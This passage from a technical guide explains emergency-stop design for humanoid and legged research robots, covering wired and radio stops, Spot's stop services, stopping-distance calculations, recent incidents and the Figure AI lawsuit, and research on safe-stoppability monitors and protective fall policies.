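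Some research robots have motor drives without safe-torque-off inputs. Their builders can put a contactor (a large relay) in the supply line from the battery to the motors. The capacitors in the drives may keep the motors going for a moment after the contactor opens, so the team has to measure the delay. A separate supply for the computer also helps, because if the stop cuts the computer's power too, the log may lose its last seconds, which the team will want to see.

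### Replacing the cable with a radio link

A wired stop suits an arm, but a robot that walks across a hall needs a wireless one. In a sound design, a handheld transmitter sends a "permission to run" message many times a second, and a receiver on the robot keeps a relay closed as long as valid messages arrive. The receiver opens the relay if it gets a stop message or if no valid message arrives within the timeout. From the relay onwards, the circuit is the same as in a wired stop.

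Some remote controls send a message only when someone presses the button, so a flat transmitter battery goes unnoticed until the button fails in an emergency. An operator can check for this design by switching off the transmitter while the robot is on its gantry. If the motors keep running, the remote can't be relied on as an emergency stop, and the robot needs another one.

A continuous signal turns most radio faults into unwanted stops, though some faults remain hidden.

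| Radio fault | Effect with a continuous signal | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The transmitter is out of range or behind a metal wall | Unwanted stop | Carry it around the whole area before the run |
| Other equipment interferes | Unwanted stop | Log the time and place of every dropout |
| The transmitter's battery runs out | Unwanted stop | Check the charge and keep a spare |
| The transmitter is paired with another robot | The wrong robot stops | Press the button at start-up and see which robot responds |
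| Messages wait in a queue | The stop comes late | Have the receiver reject messages that are too old |
| The operator drops the transmitter | None, because it keeps sending permission | Give a second person another stop |

Ordinary Wi-Fi makes delays more likely because the stop command shares the network with video, logs and other people's devices. The G1 notes warn that Wi-Fi delays vary and recommend against using Wi-Fi for real-time, safety-critical control.

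### What a software stop can replace

A software stop sends its command through ordinary programs and networks. It can replace the normal stop at the end of a task, and it lets someone in another room halt the robot. It can also start a gentler stop than a power cut, or react when communication is lost. But it can't replace the wired circuit that protects people within the robot's reach. A press on a laptop's screen stops a motor only if the laptop, the network and the robot's computer are all working, and engineers can rarely calculate how often such a chain fails.

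Two stops on the same robot may also do different things. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* describes two for its RBQ quadruped. A push button on the robot's rear puts all joints into strong damping, so the robot may settle to the floor. The "Emergency" button in the app cuts power to all motors. The company warns that the legs don't lock after the power is off and that the robot can still slide or roll on slopes, stairs and slippery floors. An operator who knows only the rear button might use the app on a staircase and expect the robot to sink gently.

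### Spot's stop service

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes the software stop for the company's quadruped robot, Spot. One or more programs outside the robot, called *endpoints*, must keep confirming that they can communicate with it. An endpoint might run on a laptop that displays a red button.

**Configuration.** A program first configures the robot with an exact number of endpoints, each with a role and a timeout. On software version 3.2 and earlier, exactly one endpoint must have the role "PDB_rooted". The robot's firmware verifies communication with that endpoint, and its timeout can't exceed 65,530 seconds. That is more than 18 hours, so an inspector has to read the value to know whether the timeout is short enough to protect anyone.

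Setting a new emergency-stop configuration removes all registered endpoints, and Spot then behaves as if it had been ordered to cut power immediately. Teams should change the configuration only while Spot is sitting with its motors off.

**Registration.** Each endpoint then registers for one of the roles. In the simplest case, the program that set the configuration registers itself as the only endpoint. The client library in Boston Dynamics' *Estop* does this with the command "force_simple_setup", which replaces the existing configuration with a single endpoint. If a second operator also had a stop, it no longer works after someone runs the command.

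**Check-in.** A registered endpoint sends a check-in that contains a challenge and a response. The challenge is a number from the robot's previous reply. The response is the ones' complement of the challenge, which is the same binary number with every digit flipped. For a challenge of 10110010, the correct response is 01001101. The robot's reply contains a new challenge for the next check-in.

A program that only resends an old message will therefore give the wrong answer, which doesn't reset the timeout. The first check-in always produces an error because the endpoint has not yet received a challenge. The library can suppress that error, but developers should suppress it only once, or they will also hide later errors that show why the robot stopped.

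**Stop level.** Each check-in also carries one of three levels:

| Level | Effect on Spot |
|---|---|
| CUT | Motor power goes off immediately |
| SETTLE_THEN_CUT | The robot tries to stop and sit down, and then motor power goes off |
| NONE | The motors may have power, but this level doesn't turn them on |

CUT resembles a category 0 stop, and SETTLE_THEN_CUT resembles a category 1 stop. SETTLE_THEN_CUT is gentler but depends on the robot still being able to control its legs, so an operator needs both.

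The service allows motor power only if the configuration is valid, every endpoint has registered and checked in with NONE, and no endpoint has exceeded its timeout. Any one endpoint can therefore stop the robot. Adding endpoints lets more people stop the robot, but it also means that the robot can halt because a laptop running an endpoint went to sleep.

The library's stop command raises an error if the message doesn't get through. The only protection left is then the timeout, which works only if the check-ins stop. The library's helper checks in automatically at intervals. If the window with the red button freezes while the helper keeps sending NONE in the background, the robot can keep running and the operator can't stop it with the button. A developer can prevent this by making each check-in depend on a recent response from the part of the program that reads the button. Testers should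 freeze the window on purpose and see whether Spot stops.

### Spot without a stop endpoint

From version 3.3, Spot can operate without this service, and a configuration with no endpoints is valid, so powered motors don't show that anyone has a stop. On earlier versions, powered motors implied that at least one endpoint had checked in within its timeout, which could be up to 18 hours.

Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes the newer arrangement. A program gives the robot timed rules, which Boston Dynamics calls "Policies", though they are unrelated to learned policies. Each rule lists actions the robot takes automatically if check-ins stop. In the company's example, the robot records an event after 10 seconds, begins to return by itself after 15, shuts off motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60. A developer can choose to have the robot make a controlled stop before the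 motors lose power, or to cut power immediately, which also turns off the robot's computers.

These delays suit an inspection robot that often walks out of radio range, where an immediate halt would leave it stranded, but they don't protect a person standing in front of it. A robot that kept walking at 1.5 metres a second would cover 22.5 metres in the first 15 seconds.

The older stop service still works on these versions. When an endpoint registers, the robot automatically adds a timed rule with the same timeout. Boston Dynamics tells developers that they can safely remove these automatic rules, and the robot can operate without any rules. A developer can also tie a rule to a program's lease, which is the right to command the robot, and that rule can disappear when another program takes control. On version 3.3 or later, an inspector should therefore list the active endpoints and rules at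 the time of use, and again after a change of operator.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

A robot keeps moving while its receiver waits for a missing message and while its computer processes the stop. Then it has to brake:

distance = speed × (timeout + processing time) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 metres a second, has a timeout of 0.5 seconds, needs 0.1 seconds for processing and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If the radio link fails, the robot travels 0.9 metres before braking and 0.375 metres while braking, or 1.275 metres in total.

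When a person presses the stop button, their reaction time adds to the delay, and the timeout matters only if the stop message doesn't arrive. The table assumes one second to notice the danger and press the button.

| Event | Before braking | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link fails, timeout 0.1 s | 0.300 m | 0.375 m | 0.675 m |
| Link fails, timeout 0.5 s | 0.900 m | 0.375 m | 1.275 m |
| Person presses, message arrives | 1.650 m | 0.375 m | 2.025 m |
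| Person presses just as the link fails, timeout 0.5 s | 2.400 m | 0.375 m | 2.775 m |

Shortening the timeout from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds saves 0.6 metres of travel, but brief radio dropouts then cause more stops. If the transmitter sends 25 messages a second and one in a hundred goes missing at random, the robot will miss two in a row about nine times an hour, which is enough to exceed 0.1 seconds. Exceeding 0.5 seconds takes twelve in a row, which would practically never happen. Real losses come in bursts, for example when someone walks between the transmitter and the robot, so both timeouts would be exceeded more often than this estimate suggests.

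Nine unwanted stops an hour are a nuisance on a wheeled robot, but a humanoid that loses motor power at each stop will fall nine times. People tend to defeat a stop that constantly interrupts them, by raising the timeout or leaving a spare transmitter switched on in a drawer. It is better to log the link's dropouts on site, choose the shortest timeout the link can sustain, and then lower the robot's speed until its stopping distance fits the space.

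Rainbow Robotics tells RBQ users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre for safety-related stops on flat ground. That falls between the two link-failure results above. The company doesn't give a speed for this figure or say which delays it includes, so it is risky to assume that it covers human reaction time. If it doesn't, a one-second reaction at 1.5 metres a second would increase the stopping distance from 1 metre to 2.5 metres.

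The company adds that the distance can be longer on slopes and uneven floors. On a downhill slope of 10 per cent, gravity reduces the deceleration in the example by about 1 metre per second squared, which lengthens the braking distance from 0.375 to 0.56 metres. The formula also assumes that the robot brakes steadily. A legged robot that loses power or goes into damping may instead fall forwards or slide, so only a test on the real floor, at full speed and with a full load, can show how much space it needs.

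Once a robot runs, its speed affects stopping distance more than any of the delays do. At 10 metres a second, the same robot would need almost 28 metres to stop when a person notices the danger and presses a button, and nearly 17 of those metres would be braking.

A robot with too little room to stop can crash. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video of a practice sprint in Beijing in August 2026, in which a humanoid crosses the finish line, keeps running at top speed and hits a padded wall. It staggers backwards and falls, and sparks fly from its hip. In another training video, a new Unitree robot fails to slow down in time and hits an electrical box.

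Landymore gives no technical cause for either crash, and the magazine could not confirm that the first video was authentic, although people filmed the crash from several angles. It isn't known whether the first robot's policy failed to slow it, whether anything commanded it to slow, or whether anyone pressed a stop. The run-off area may have been too short for a robot that was working as designed. The padded wall needed no signal, so a physical barrier is a sensible last resort when the calculated stopping distance is uncertain.

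### Placing the buttons, and the kick in Shaoxing

A person should be able to reach a stop button without moving closer to the robot. An arm behind a fence needs a button at each entrance and at each place where someone works. For a mobile robot, the people supervising it have to keep at least one stop button with them. A button on the robot's body, like the RBQ's, lets a passer-by stop the robot if it is pushing against something, but it should not be the only one, because anyone who presses it is within reach of the legs.

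The number of buttons depends on how many places people can be in when something goes wrong. In a wired circuit, the contacts of several buttons can share one loop, so pressing any of them stops the robot. Each button needs its own test, because the one by the door may be broken even if the one at the desk works. Spare or unpaired wireless stops should be locked away, because someone in a hurry may grab one that isn't connected to anything.

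The user's notes for the G1 recommend keeping at least 2 metres clear around the robot. In the example above, a robot walking towards the operator at 1.5 metres a second needs 2.025 metres to stop after the operator presses the button, so it would still hit an operator standing at the edge of that space. The operator should stand farther away than the stopping distance plus the reach of the robot's arms and legs, preferably to one side of its path.

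On 7 September 2026, a humanoid robot in Shaoxing, China, kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand during a routine test. According to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), the operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and reports that it was supposed to mimic human movements.

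The cause is unsettled. RT en Español reports that the developers blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. Neither outlet reports whether the remote was the only stop, whether the operator had already pressed it, or how the test ended, so we can't tell whether the stop failed or nobody had time to use it.

Either explanation would be a fault in the robot's control, and a separate stop circuit should work despite both. But the circuit doesn't help if the operator has dropped the only button. Requiring a continuous radio signal wouldn't help either, because an undamaged transmitter keeps sending permission to run after it lands. One remedy is an enabling switch, which the operator must hold in a middle position and which stops the robot when released or squeezed hard. On a humanoid, every slip of the hand causes a stop, so this switch suits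 short tests with the robot on a slack rope better than long runs. A simpler remedy, which works for every type of robot, is to have a second person stand somewhere else with an independent stop.

### When an update changes the stop command

On many humanoids, the emergency command is a combination of buttons on a handset, and a software update can change it. The G1 notes give these combinations:

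| Result | Firmware 1.0.2 | Firmware 1.0.4 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Damping (the emergency command) | L1 and A | L2 and B |
| Zero torque | L1 and B | L2 and Y |
| Squat | L1 and down | L2 and A |

An operator who remembers the "B" from a newer G1 and the "L1" from an older one will press L1 and B. On the older firmware, that puts a standing robot into zero-torque mode, so it collapses. Pressing L2 and A, another easy mix-up, makes a newer robot squat instead of stopping.

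The notes suggest identifying the firmware by trying L2 and B first, then L1 and A if nothing happens. This test is reasonable at start-up, while the gantry holds the robot, but nobody should do it in an emergency. The handset should have a label showing the right combination and the firmware version. A team with several robots should keep them all on one version and repeat the stop test after every update, even one meant only to improve walking.

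As with the Go1's handset, a stop combination may have no effect while a program commands the joints directly, so operators have to test it in the mode the policy will use. According to the notes, the G1 leaves debug mode only when someone restarts it, so an operator can't quickly switch back to normal mode to use that mode's stop command.

### Who is allowed to send a stop

Accepting a stop from anyone is nearly always best for an arm on a fixed base, because a false stop only wastes time. But a stranger who can cut a humanoid's motor power can drop the robot onto someone, so its stop needs protection against misuse. Permission to run needs even stronger protection, because a forged message could keep a robot moving after its real operator has pressed stop.

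Spot's challenge and response don't provide this protection by themselves. The rule for computing the response is public and needs no secret, so a correct response shows that the other program is responding, but not who runs it. The robot has to check who runs the program in another way, such as a login when the program connects.

A dedicated wireless stop can authenticate its messages with a secret key that only the transmitter and receiver hold. The transmitter adds a counter to each message and computes a short code from the message, the counter and the key. The receiver computes the same code and ignores the message if the two don't match. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid code, and a recording of an old message fails because its counter is out of date. If valid messages stop arriving, the timeout stops the robot.

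The operator must log in or pair the transmitter at start-up, before any emergency, because pressing the stop button must never open a password prompt. An attacker can still cause a stop by jamming the radio, and no code can prevent that. This is another reason to design the robot to stop without falling.

### The lawsuit over Figure AI's emergency stop

Outsiders can rarely see how a manufacturer designed its emergency stop, so they rely on certification, in which an independent body examines the circuit and its failure rate. A lawsuit against the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI concerns this kind of work. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that the company fired him days after he raised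 safety concerns with its executives.

According to Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025), Gruendel claims that Figure removed or downgraded safety features, including a certification for the emergency stop, and that employees stood close to the robots without reliable stop controls. He also says a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door and narrowly missed an employee. The law firm DDG adds, in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), that he had recommended in writing that the company keep a certified emergency stop. According to the complaint, Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed warnings, which also covered the end of safety certification work.

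Figure rejects this account. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would refute the allegations in court (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI*). In early December 2026, *Leader spotlight* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reported that none of the claims had been tested at trial.

Even a verdict may not show whether the stop was adequate. One of the California laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, so he could win without proving that any robot had a defective stop. Figure could win by showing that it fired him for other reasons. If the company did drop the certification, the stop may still have worked, but buyers and employees would have had to rely on the company's assurance that it did. Anyone assessing a robot can ask for the certificate and check that it lists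 the emergency stop function, the level that function reached and the hardware version of the robot being assessed.

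## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

A stop circuit can control the motors without the policy, but its designer still has to decide what the motors should do next. An arm with brakes can simply lose its torque, but something has to bring a standing humanoid to rest after the button is pressed and before the power goes off.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a version of its humanoid Digit, used in early deployments, that relied on a safety controller outside the robot and would fall if communication failed. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power after someone presses the emergency stop button until Digit can stop without falling. Losing communication should also trigger a stop, so the program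 that brings a humanoid to rest has to run on the robot.

### Five ways to stop

| Response | What has to work | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Cut torque | The stop circuit | Collapses at once |
| Damping | The circuit and powered motor drives | Sinks or topples while its joints resist |
| Sit or kneel | Power, sensors and a balance controller, for several seconds | Comes to rest in a low posture that needs little or no power |
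| Step to a stable stand | The same, plus free floor around the robot | Stays upright, but only while it has power |
| Protective fall | Power, sensors and a trained fall policy | Falls in a way that limits damage |

The gentler responses need more of the robot to be working, and in an emergency some parts may have failed. Stepping also needs space. CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* describes a humanoid that ran a few steps to regain its balance after a researcher pushed it. This works well in an empty room, but elsewhere a bystander could be standing where the robot needs to step.

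Damping, the emergency command on the Unitree H1 and G1, is less gentle than its name suggests. A joint in damping mode turns at a speed equal to the load divided by the damping gain, because at that speed its resistance balances the load. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated damping on a G1 with a gain of 10. At that gain, a knee carrying 20 newton-metres folds at 2 radians a second, so the robot is down in about a second. The load grows as the knee bends, which speeds up the descent.

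Damping doesn't help the robot balance either, so a robot that is leaning forwards when someone presses the button keeps tipping forwards. Raising the damping gain makes the knees fold more slowly, but a very high gain makes the robot topple like a pole.

Every response except cutting torque needs powered motors. A category 0 circuit therefore rules out the other four, and a category 1 circuit allows them only until its timer runs out. The H1 can take five seconds to sit down, so if the relay cuts torque after half a second, the robot falls when it has barely begun to move. The delay must be longer than the slowest successful stop the team has measured. However, a robot whose controller has failed then stays powered for the whole delay. Switching to damping as soon as the trunk tilts beyond a set angle can limit this risk.

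### The right response depends on where the robot is

Cutting torque is a good choice when the robot hangs from a gantry on a taut rope. It depends on fewer things working than any other response, it stops any thrashing, and the rope carries the robot's weight. If the robot is beside a person, however, cutting torque may be the worst response available. If the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram G1 drops 0.6 metres, the fall releases about 206 joules, roughly as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from two metres.

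| Situation | Sensible first response | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging from a taut rope | Cut torque or damping | Balancing or stepping, because there is no floor to push against |
| Standing with the rope slack | Damping | Stepping, which can take the robot out from under the hoist |
| Walking alone behind a barrier | Stand or sit, then power off; damping if that fails | Cutting torque in mid-stride |
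| Standing beside a person | Stand still, then sit or kneel if there is room | Cutting torque |
| Pressing someone against a fixed object | Release the joints that are pressing, and keep the legs standing | Holding the pose |
| Already falling | A protective fall, or damping | Continuing to run the walking policy |

These choices are judgements, and a team has to check them on its own robot. The choice is hardest when a person is trapped. A robot that stands still can keep pressing on the person, as the die-casting robot did in 1984, but one that goes limp may fall on the person it has just released. Few stop buttons treat the arms and legs differently, so a team benefits from finding out beforehand which joints the button affects.

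A quadruped falls a shorter distance and can usually settle onto its belly, so damping suits it in most places except slopes and stairs. Fixed arms and wheeled bases don't need any of the balancing responses. A humanoid upper body on a wheeled base may need some of them, because it can tip over if it brakes hard with its arms stretched out.

A single emergency button can't detect which row of the table applies, so teams can set its response for each stage of operation, for example damping during gantry work and a controlled stand once the robot walks freely. The setting becomes part of the deployment configuration, and someone has to check it whenever the stage changes.

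### Safely stoppable states

Whether a controlled stop works also depends on what the robot is doing when the stop begins. A humanoid standing on both feet can stay standing. If it is in mid-stride or has one hand inside a cart, it may be unable to reach its resting posture without falling or hitting something.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, turned this into an exact definition. A fallback controller takes over from the policy and tries to bring the robot to the minimum-risk condition, which in their work is an upright stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set posture. For a robot in state *x* when the stop begins, the stoppability value is

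V(*x*) = Pr(the robot reaches the resting state at some time *T* ≤ *T*max, and stays safe at every moment from 0 to *T*, given a stop triggered in *x*)

"Safe" means that the robot does not fall, has no forbidden collision and keeps every joint within its limits. *T*max is the time allowed for the stop. The state is safely stoppable if V(*x*) ≥ α, where α is the probability of success the team requires.

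Suppose a team starts a simulated robot in the same state 200 times, with small differences in floor friction and motor strength, and the fallback controller succeeds 190 times. V is about 0.95, so the state is safely stoppable if the team requires a 90 per cent success rate, but not if it requires 99 per cent. A run counts as a failure if the robot hits someone on the way to its stance, even if it gets there, or if it is still swaying when the time runs out.

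The value depends on the fallback controller as much as on the state. A robot reaching under a shelf is not safely stoppable if the controller always raises the arms, but it may be if the controller leaves them where they are. A team that changes its fallback controller therefore has to work out the safely stoppable states again, even if the policy is the same.

### How PRISM learns the boundary

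Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and measuring it on a real humanoid would mean many falls. Sun and colleagues instead trained a neural network, the monitor, to estimate it from simulated stops. Each simulated stop either succeeds or fails, but a network trained on thousands of them learns to estimate the probability of success.

Most states in a well-rehearsed task are easy to stop from, so evenly spaced samples say little about the boundary. The researchers' method, PRISM, concentrates the samples where the monitor makes mistakes:

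1. The team records three runs of the task and picks states at even intervals. A simulator runs the fallback controller from each state and records whether the stop succeeds.
2. The team trains a first monitor on these results.
3. It tests the monitor on a fixed set of other states and finds the region with the largest errors.
4. It records three more runs, samples them densely where they pass through that region and sparsely elsewhere, and simulates a stop from each sample.
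5. It adds the results to the training data, retrains the monitor and returns to step 3.

After 17 rounds, PRISM had used 54 runs and 7,339 simulated stops. In simulation, the monitor correctly classified 87.9 per cent of the unstoppable states and 94.3 per cent of the stoppable ones. Sampling evenly from 54 runs gave slightly better figures, 89.2 and 94.8 per cent, but took 12,564 simulated stops. Sampling evenly from 30 runs took about as many stops as PRISM, but the monitor then identified only 78.3 per cent of the unstoppable states.

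### What the monitor achieved on the G1

The test task was to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. The researchers recorded 40 runs on a real G1. The robot's surroundings were virtual, so it had nothing to hit. An augmented-reality headset displayed them around the robot, and the simulator checked for collisions.

| Test | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
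|---|---|---|
| Five held-out runs of the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Simulation, default conditions | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| Simulation, higher friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Simulation, threshold 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% |
| Simulation, threshold 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% |
| Simulation, threshold 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% |

The first row uses starting states from the real robot but simulates the stops, so the 94.1 per cent measures how well the monitor predicts the simulator's outcomes. The figure would hold for real stops only if the simulator models contact and friction correctly.

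In the real-robot training data, about 35 per cent of the states were unstoppable. At that rate, 1,000 new states would include 350 unstoppable ones, of which the monitor would catch 329 and miss 21. It would also raise a false alarm in 195 of the 650 stoppable states. The researchers defend this bias towards caution by arguing that a missed danger is far worse than a needless stop, but a robot that stopped at every alarm would seldom finish its task.

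PRISM's advantage is also less clear on the real runs than in simulation. Compared with even sampling of 33 runs, it found 0.8 percentage points more of the unstoppable states but recognised 7.3 points fewer of the stoppable ones. Moving the threshold can produce a similar trade-off, so the monitor may be more cautious rather than better at telling the states apart. However, PRISM used 40 per cent fewer simulated stops.

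Most failures happened while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and it could usually be stopped safely during steady walking. In the typical failure, the legs stood still and the upper body hit something as the robot moved into its resting posture. An operator who can choose when to stop this robot should therefore wait until it has stepped away from the cart. The designer could prevent many of these failures by having the arms retrace their path.

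Higher friction made the robot fall in a different way, because when the feet can't slip slightly, the abrupt braking tips the robot over their edges. The share of unstoppable states in the test rose from 30.5 to 36.8 per cent, and the monitor missed a quarter of these states because its training had not covered such falls. A team should test controlled stops on its grippiest floor, such as a rubber mat, as well as its most slippery one.

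Anyone who uses the monitor should check whether raising its threshold, α, makes it more or less cautious. The definition implies that a higher α should make it more cautious, because a state then needs a higher probability of success to pass. In the published results, however, the lowest threshold is the most cautious. A likely explanation is that the network's output measures risk instead of success, since the researchers' plot of a full run shows unsafe states as positive and safe ones as negative. An engineer who followed the definition and chose 0.57 over 0.47 for extra safety would miss 18.5 per cent of the unstoppable states instead of 0.6 per cent.

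### Why 99 per cent accuracy isn't SIL 2

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 per cent of unsafe states satisfies the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2, but a SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the button or sensor to the robot at rest, and the monitor is only one part of it. A SIL 2 function that has to act less than once a year may fail dangerously in up to 1 per cent of demands. At a threshold of 0.47, the monitor missed 0.62 per cent of the unstoppable states, which would be within that limit if every missed state counted as a failure. If the sensors, computer, wiring and fallback controller together also failed in 0.5 per cent of demands, the total would be 1.12 per cent, which is over the limit.

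When the researchers sampled the simulated task evenly, nearly 29 per cent of the states were unstoppable, so pressing the stop button at a random moment would cause a collision or a fall more than a quarter of the time. Even a perfect monitor would only predict these failures. To reduce risk, the monitor has to start the stop before the robot enters an unstoppable state, or the robot needs another response ready. The researchers leave connecting the monitor to the robot's switching logic to future work.

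The monitor is also less accurate outside the simulation's usual conditions. On the real runs, it missed 5.9 per cent of the unstoppable states, almost six times the SIL 2 limit, and under higher friction it missed 25.3 per cent. A more cautious threshold would lower both figures but reject more stoppable states, and at a threshold of 0.47 the monitor already rejected 38 per cent of those in simulation.

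A working robot may well need the stop to act more than once a year, and in that case SIL 2 limits dangerous failures per hour. We can't convert accuracy per state into that rate without knowing how often the robot needs to stop and in which states. The monitor is a promising way to find weak points in a fallback controller, but the SIL 2 claim doesn't follow from these results.

### Safe-Stop and the choice to fall

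*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes Safe-Stop, a system that chooses between a controlled stop and damping when the stop command arrives. If two separate estimators both indicate that a stop is feasible, a learned stop policy tries to bring the robot to rest. Otherwise, the robot goes into damping.

One estimator learns from the stop policy's successes and failures, much like the monitor in PRISM. The other uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that works backwards from the conditions the robot must avoid and the state it must reach. Such methods give each state a value that reflects the smallest safety margin on the way to the target, such as how close the trunk comes to its maximum tilt. The network learns each value partly from the value of the next state, so information about a fall spreads back to the states that lead to it.

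An invented example shows the benefit and drawback of the agreement rule. Suppose each estimator wrongly approves 5 per cent of unstoppable states. If their errors are independent, both approve only 0.25 per cent. If they fail on the same states, perhaps because both learned from the same simulator, the figure stays at 5 per cent. Suppose each also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of stoppable states. If these errors are independent, 19 per cent of stoppable states are rejected by at least one estimator, and each time the robot goes down when it could have stayed on its feet.

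The harm from an unnecessary stop depends on whether anyone is near the robot. A collapse behind a barrier leads to repairs and downtime, but a collapse beside a person creates the hazard that the stop was meant to prevent. A threshold for triggering the stop that was chosen to protect the robot may therefore be wrong for a space shared with people.

Safe-Stop's stop policy and estimators don't depend on the policy that was running before the stop, so a team can retrain its walking policy without retraining them. However, the new policy may lead the robot into states that their training didn't include, so the team still needs to repeat the stop tests. This independence probably also limits what the estimators can predict about the surroundings. If a robot's hand is inside a cart, an estimator that receives only the robot's posture and motion can't predict that the arm is about to hit the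 side.

Damping also works poorly in that situation. In the G1 task, the legs were usually stable when the arm hit something, so damping would turn a collision into a fall. Sun and colleagues suggest adding recovery policies that first bring the robot back to a state where it can stop safely. For example, a robot could draw its hand out of the cart before starting to stop.

### Falls that nobody can prevent

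Once a fall is unavoidable, the robot can still affect how it lands. Meng and colleagues built a system for the G1 in which a small network predicts falls and a separate policy takes over when a fall is predicted. They trained both on simulated falls with causes such as sensor noise, pushes, slips, trips and control delays.

The fall policy learned from penalties for hard impacts. The penalty for a force on the head or hands was 1,000 times the penalty for the same force on a shin or shoulder, and 2,000 times the penalty for one on the torso. In most simulated falls, the trained robot pulled in its legs so that its lower body landed first. It also turned its waist by up to 180 degrees, which no person could do.

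The researchers compared four responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

| Response | Peak joint torque | Peak contact force | Contact with head, hands or other protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking policy | 613 N·m | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold the standing posture | 402 N·m | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Damping | 304 N·m | 3,138 N | 56% |
| Trained fall policy | 132 N·m | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

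The fall policy's headline results are 78.4 per cent less joint torque and 68.3 per cent less contact force than a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, which most operators would use, the reductions are 57 and 59 per cent. The measured gain was smaller on the real G1, where the peak impulse over a tenth of a second fell by 22.1 per cent, from 367.1 to 286.1 newton-seconds. However, impulse is a different quantity from peak force, and it fell by only 18 per cent in simulation too.

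Two other studies tested what happens when the motors exert no torque. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this passive collapse produced the highest accelerations and joint forces in a simulated comparison. Their policy, which learned from five human demonstrations of falling and getting up, reduced both. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) pushed simulated G1s in eight directions and disabled single leg motors while the robots walked. Zero torque gave the worst results for contact force, the energy of the moving parts and joints slamming into their end stops. An ordinary walking policy gave worse contact-force and end-stop results than holding the default posture.

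Damping is probably better for the robot than zero torque, but this is an inference across different simulations, because none of the three studies compares the two directly. Shi and colleagues found zero torque worse than holding a posture. Meng and colleagues found damping about equal to holding a posture on contact force and better on joint torque.

A robot doesn't always fall when it briefly loses torque. In a test meant to imitate a sudden power failure, Xu and colleagues show a G1 regaining its balance after half a second without torque. They had trained its policy in simulation with the motors switched off for up to a second at the start of each run. The policy also makes the robot stand up again after a fall, which is useful if it has tripped. After an emergency stop, though, the safety layer has to keep the robot from getting up, because someone may be bending over it.

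### False alarms from a fall predictor

A fall policy's usefulness depends on correctly deciding when to use it. Meng and colleagues' predictor uses the tilt and rotation of the pelvis and the angle and speed of each joint, all of which the robot already measures. They could make it warn earlier or later by changing how much of each recorded fall they labelled as falling.

| Labelled as falling | False alarms among stable states | Average warning before impact |
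|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 seconds | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 seconds | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 seconds | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

The predictor makes 50 predictions a second, so a false-alarm rate of 0.06 per cent would mean about 108 false alarms an hour if its errors were independent. Each one could put a stable robot on the floor. Real errors come in clusters, and the simulated runs included deliberate disturbances, so ordinary walking should cause fewer false alarms. In push tests on the real G1, the predictor raised none. Before relying on it, a team should count false alarms per hour over long periods of normal work. Requiring three warnings in a row would filter out isolated errors and shorten the warning time by only 0.04 seconds.

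The researchers had to retrain the predictor when they switched to a walking controller with a different gait, so a team that retrains its walking policy has to test the predictor again. The fall policy worked with the new controller without changes and halved the peak contact force compared with damping. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. The real G1 made protective movements when it stepped off a 30-centimetre platform, but the researchers say their policy can't adequately handle stairs and ledges, which often cause the worst damage.

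### Protecting people as well as the robot

These studies mostly measure damage to the robot, but a fall that spares the robot can be worse for someone standing next to it. Meng and colleagues' robot stretches out its arms to brace itself, and Shi and colleagues' robot spreads its legs to lower its centre of mass. Both movements widen the area the robot sweeps as it falls. All three policies use only the robot's internal sensors, so they can't detect a person and steer the fall away from them.

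The training rewards don't account for bystanders, so a policy could learn to shield an expensive camera by landing on whatever is beside the robot. Shi and colleagues' measure of motion energy, half the mass of each body part times its speed squared, comes closest to measuring the risk to bystanders. Their trained policy had the lowest motion energy and zero torque had the highest, which suggests that slowing the fall can help both the robot and people nearby. In the CMU Robotics Institute article, a researcher named Zhang says that humanoids that "panic and flail violently" as they fall are unsafe for people near them.

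The predictor gives 0.41 seconds of warning, less time than people needed just to release a button in the Japanese experiment that Helander and Karwan describe. The robot can move its arms in that time, but a bystander can hardly begin to step back. Distance still protects people better than any fall policy, so people near a humanoid should stay farther away than its height plus the length of a recovery step.

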